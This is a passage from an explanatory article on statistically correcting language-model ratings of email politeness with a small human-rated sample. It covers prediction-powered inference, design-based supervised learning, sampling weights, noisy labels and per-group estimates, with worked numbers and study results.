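If the gaps have a variance of 0.50, the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.80/10,000 + 0.50/200), or about 0.051. If the company instead ignored the model and averaged the 200 human ratings, and those had a variance of 0.83, the standard error would be √(0.83/200), or 0.064. The correction therefore makes 200 human ratings as informative as about 320 would be without it.

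The model's ratings improve the estimate by indicating how the sample differs from the full set of emails. Suppose they average 3.64 for the 200 sampled emails and 3.60 for the full set. The sampled emails are then probably slightly politer than the full set. People rated the sample 3.39 on average, so the correction lowers the estimate by 0.04, to 3.35.

To compare departments, the company has to estimate a separate gap for each. Subtracting 0.25 from both averages would leave the false difference of 0.20 unchanged. If 100 of the human ratings come from each department, the estimated gaps might be −0.35 and −0.15, which bring both averages to 3.35. But the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, so the company couldn't reliably detect a real difference much smaller than 0.3 points.

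This correction is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for averages, quantiles such as the median, and regression coefficients. The confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about how the model works or how good it is. With a bad model, the gaps between model and human ratings vary widely, which widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

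However, the model's ratings must not depend on the reference sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the model and to correct it makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. The same can happen if the company picks the prompt whose ratings best match the 200 human ratings, so it should choose the prompt using other emails, as it would for a replacement test.

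### When the gain is small

If the model's ratings are poor enough, the simple correction is less precise than the human ratings alone, because it adds the model's noise to theirs. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a tuning parameter, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (model average for all emails − model average in the sample)

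Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human ratings. When estimating an average, the best value is close to the slope of the line that predicts human ratings from the model's. In the example, this is about 0.71, which lowers the standard error from 0.051 to 0.047.

The table shows how many human ratings a reference sample of 200 is worth, depending on the correlation between the model's ratings and the individual human ratings. The figures apply when both sets of ratings have the same spread and the company has far more than 200 emails.

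| Correlation | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

For politeness, disagreement among raters limits how much a model's predictions can improve the estimate. POPQUORN's agreement coefficient is 0.43, so even a perfect predictor of each email's average rating would correlate with single ratings at only about √0.43, or 0.66. With that predictor, a sample of 200 human ratings would give at most the precision of about 350 ratings used alone.

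Having several people rate each email raises the correlation. But if the company wants only an average, it gets a more precise one for the same money by having 600 emails rated once each than by having 200 emails rated three times each. The company does need several ratings per email to estimate the share of emails with a consensus rating of 4 or more, because that share depends on each email's average rating.

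### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know how ratings vary with several things at once, such as the sender's department, seniority and length of service. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues proposed, makes this possible by giving every email an adjusted rating that can go into an ordinary regression. It has four steps:

1. Draw the reference sample with known probabilities and have people rate it.
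2. Train a small statistical model to predict the human rating from the language model's rating and other information, such as the department. To keep an email's own human rating from influencing its prediction, split the emails into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
3. Calculate the adjusted rating of every email.
4. Run the regression on the adjusted ratings.

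The formula for the third step is:

adjusted rating = prediction + (*R*/π) × (human rating − prediction)

Here *R* is 1 if a person rated the email and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the email entered the reference sample. For an email that nobody rated, the adjusted rating is the prediction. If the company samples 200 of 10,000 emails, π is 0.02. An email with a prediction of 3.4 and a human rating of 3 then gets an adjusted rating of 3.4 + 50 × (−0.4), or −16.6. This makes no sense as a rating of that one email because its prediction error is also counted on behalf of 49 emails that nobody rated. The adjusted ratings are right on average, so they work for averages and regressions but not for deciding which emails to send.

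If the prediction is the language model's rating, the average adjusted rating is the model's average rating plus the average gap, as in the simplest correction.

### Why the sampling probabilities must be known

Suppose the model rates 8,000 ordinary emails 0.10 points too high and 2,000 sarcastic ones 0.85 points too high, so its average error is still 0.25. A manager who finds the sarcastic emails more interesting has people rate 100 of each kind. In this sample, the human ratings average 0.475 points below the model's, so the simple correction gives an overall average of 3.125 instead of the correct 3.35.

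The sample is still usable if the company drew both sets at random and recorded how. Each ordinary email had a 1 in 80 chance of selection and each sarcastic one a 1 in 20 chance, so each sampled ordinary email should count as 80 emails and each sarcastic one as 20. The weighted gap is −(100 × 80 × 0.10 + 100 × 20 × 0.85)/10,000, which is −0.25. If the manager had instead picked whichever emails they noticed, nobody would know the right weights. If some emails had no chance of selection, perhaps because the model was confident about them, no weighting could reveal the model's errors on those emails.

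Sampling texts for human labeling with unequal probabilities can also save money. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, the researchers asked the model how confident it was in each label and used the first human labels to learn how confidence related to error. They then gave texts with larger expected errors a higher chance of being sampled. They used this method to estimate how hedging affects the perceived politeness of online requests, and ran similar tests on stance and media bias. The method needed over 25% fewer human labels in all three settings.

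### How well the corrections work in practice

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. In one test, they estimated what share of texts belonged to each category, using 100 human labels and labels from Flan-UL2, an older open model. The table shows four of the tasks. The typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points, and coverage is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true share.

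| Task | Model's accuracy | Typical error, model only | Typical error, human labels only | Typical error, corrected | Coverage, model only | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% | 96.2% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67.2% | 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17.4% | 94.1% |

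The correction fixed the confidence intervals in every case, but its estimates were only slightly more precise than those from the 100 human labels alone. They were about as precise as estimates from 104 human labels for toxicity and 135 for misinformation. For emotion, the model's uncorrected estimate had the smallest typical error because the model's mistakes happened to nearly cancel out. Someone without human labels couldn't have known that the uncorrected estimate would be accurate for emotion but not for toxicity.

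The results in *Large Language Model Hacking* are less favourable to correction. Filling in missing human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false findings for 30–38% of hypotheses where there was no real difference. The false-finding rate was about 10% with 100 human labels and no model labels, and the intended 5% with confidence-based sampling and a correction. But the corrected estimates missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mix of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed differences, with an overall error of about 20%.

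The guarantee that a tuned correction is never worse than human labels alone holds for large samples, so this result need not contradict it. Some of the tasks had dozens of categories, so even 1,000 human labels might include only a few texts from a given category. In some tasks, the human sample also covered up to 70% of all the texts, so the model's ratings could add little. A company with 10,000 emails and 200 human ratings on a five-point scale is better placed to benefit, but it should still compare the corrected interval with the one from the human ratings alone, and not expect a large improvement.

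### Keeping the model's probabilities

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether a correction works better when it uses the model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B write out these probabilities for news sentences, online comments that might be hate speech, and reports of protests. They estimated regression coefficients with 300 to 500 human judgements and repeated the sampling 2,000 times.

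With the simple correction, keeping the probabilities reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% across all nine combinations of model and dataset. With design-based supervised learning, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%. At the smaller budgets tested, this was equivalent to needing 6–12% fewer human judgements for news and 7–11% fewer for protests, but the saving was smaller for hate speech. Asking for probabilities costs very little, so even a small saving is worthwhile. A company could keep the probabilities of all five politeness ratings, although the experiment didn't test numerical scales.

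The hate speech results also show that the simple correction can make estimates less accurate. Human labels alone had a typical error of 5.2 percentage points, while five of the six simple corrections had errors of 5.6 to 6.3. Design-based supervised learning had errors of 4.7 to 4.9, because it learned how much weight to give the model's labels.

For protests, the uncorrected labels had smaller errors (3.4 to 4.1 points) than any of the corrected ones (4.1 to 5.4 points). With a strong model and a few hundred human labels, the noise that a correction adds can exceed the bias it removes. But on news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected labels were off by 12 to 17 points, and correcting them lowered this to between 10 and 12. Correction is therefore useful mainly because it protects against large errors that the user can't see and gives a confidence interval that contains the true value as often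 as stated.

### When the human labels are also unreliable

The methods so far treat the human labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, consider a common arrangement in which two people label each text in the reference sample and an expert decides some of the cases. They add a second correction inside the first:

adjusted label = *g* + (*R*/π) × (*m* − *g*) + (*RV*/πρ) × (expert's label − *m*)

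Here *g* is a prediction of the expert's label for any text, based on the automated label. The prediction *m* is better because it also uses the two human labels, but it is available only for the reference sample. *V* is 1 if the expert reviewed the text, and ρ is the probability that the expert reviews it. The expert can review a larger share of the texts on which the two people disagreed, but must also review some on which they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

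Chew and Williams tested this on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments by estimating how much less often logged-in editors make personal attacks. The automated labels came from a simple word-based classifier. The true coefficient was −1.42.

| Method | Average error | Typical error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated labels only | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0% |
| Correction with the two people's majority label | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0% |
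| Correction with only the expert-reviewed texts | 0.005 | 0.098 | 93.5% |
| Correction with both | 0.009 | 0.083 | 97.5% |

Treating two crowd workers' labels as correct removed very little of the error. Using them as evidence about the expert's labels reduced the typical error by 15% compared with discarding them. In a simulation with a weak classifier and very inconsistent raters, using the labels as evidence gave almost no benefit.

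The "expert" in the Wikipedia test was an estimate from the labels of a separate panel of crowd workers. The test shows that the method can recover that panel's view, but not that the panel was right. This matters even more for politeness, where an expert's opinion of an email isn't necessarily better than anyone else's. A company that wants people's average rating doesn't need an expert, because random errors average out. It should exclude careless raters only if their answers lean in one direction, such as people who click 5 every time.

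### Separate corrections for each group of raters

A single correction produces one average for all raters, but *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* estimates an average for each demographic group, using POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness ratings. The researchers took 1,000 ratings from each task and revealed 200 of them in each of 20 trials. They chose the 200 either uniformly at random or by starting with a random batch and then sampling more from the kinds of raters whose ratings the model predicted badly. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, with errors in percentage points.

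| Task and method | Average error, three age groups | Error, age 50 and over | Coverage, age 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, persona prompt only | 7.0 | 12.9 | 85% |
| Politeness, uniform sampling | 6.4 | 13.6 | 85% |
| Politeness, targeted sampling | 7.1 | 11.2 | 95% |
| Offensiveness, persona prompt only | 19.7 | 28.4 | 15% |
| Offensiveness, uniform sampling | 3.9 | 5.6 | 90% |
| Offensiveness, targeted sampling | 6.0 | 5.2 | 95% |

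Correction greatly improved the estimates for offensiveness but barely helped for politeness, where the model's errors were already small. Targeted sampling slightly improved the estimates for the oldest group but made the average across groups worse, because it took ratings away from the other groups. The evidence for the oldest group's improvement is weak, since with 20 trials, coverage of 95% instead of 85% means 19 successes instead of 17.

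The main limitation was the small number of ratings. In the politeness task, people aged 50 and over supplied about 9 of the 200 ratings under uniform sampling and 12 under targeted sampling. A company that cares about this group should recruit a fixed number of its members, such as 100, rather than hope a general sample includes enough.

The model also helps less when comparing groups of raters than when comparing departments. If older and younger people rate the same 200 emails, and the model gives each email one rating, the model's ratings cancel out when we subtract one group's corrected average from the other's, leaving only the difference between the two human averages. The model helps only if the groups rate different emails, or if a persona prompt captures some of the real difference between the groups.

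### Software

A spreadsheet is enough for the simplest correction. For regressions, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists several free packages. In Python, ppi_py implements prediction-powered inference. In R, dsl implements design-based supervised learning, and ipd offers several methods through one interface. Most of the packages are designed for regressions in which the rating is the outcome. If the rating is a predictor instead, dsl and another R package, pspa, can correct for its errors.

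### Whose average the correction estimates

The company's corrected estimate of 3.35 has a 95% confidence interval from 3.25 to 3.45. This interval is for the average rating that people like those in the reference sample would give. If the 200 ratings came from American crowd workers, but the emails go to clients in Japan who would rate them 3.00 on average, the interval would miss the clients' average, and nothing in the calculation would show the error. Wang and Li likewise note that their method can't correct systematic errors in the human labels.

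Unlike answers to a question of fact, politeness ratings may differ between groups of raters without either group being less accurate, so the company has to choose whose ratings to estimate. A mixed pool still requires this choice, because its average depends on the mix. If people under 50 would average 3.5 and older people 3.1, a pool with equal numbers of each gives 3.3, and one with three younger people for every older one gives 3.4. If the company recorded the raters' ages, it can reweight the ratings to match its readers, but it has to decide who those readers are.

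The number of raters matters too. The standard error of 0.051 assumes that the 200 ratings are independent, as they would be if 200 people rated one email each. If four people rated 50 emails each, one strict rater could lower a quarter of the ratings. If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the true standard error would be about 0.20, four times the calculated value. With 40 people rating five emails each, it would be about 0.08.

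An average of 3.35 can also hide a minority who find the emails rude. The company can apply the same correction to the share of human ratings that are 1 or 2. The model would estimate that share for each email, and the company would then add the average gap between the real answers (1 if the person gave a 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise) and the model's estimates. If 15% of the ratings are that low, it could mean that a few people dislike most of the emails or that most people dislike a few. To find out which, the company needs each rater to judge many emails and several raters to judge each one.
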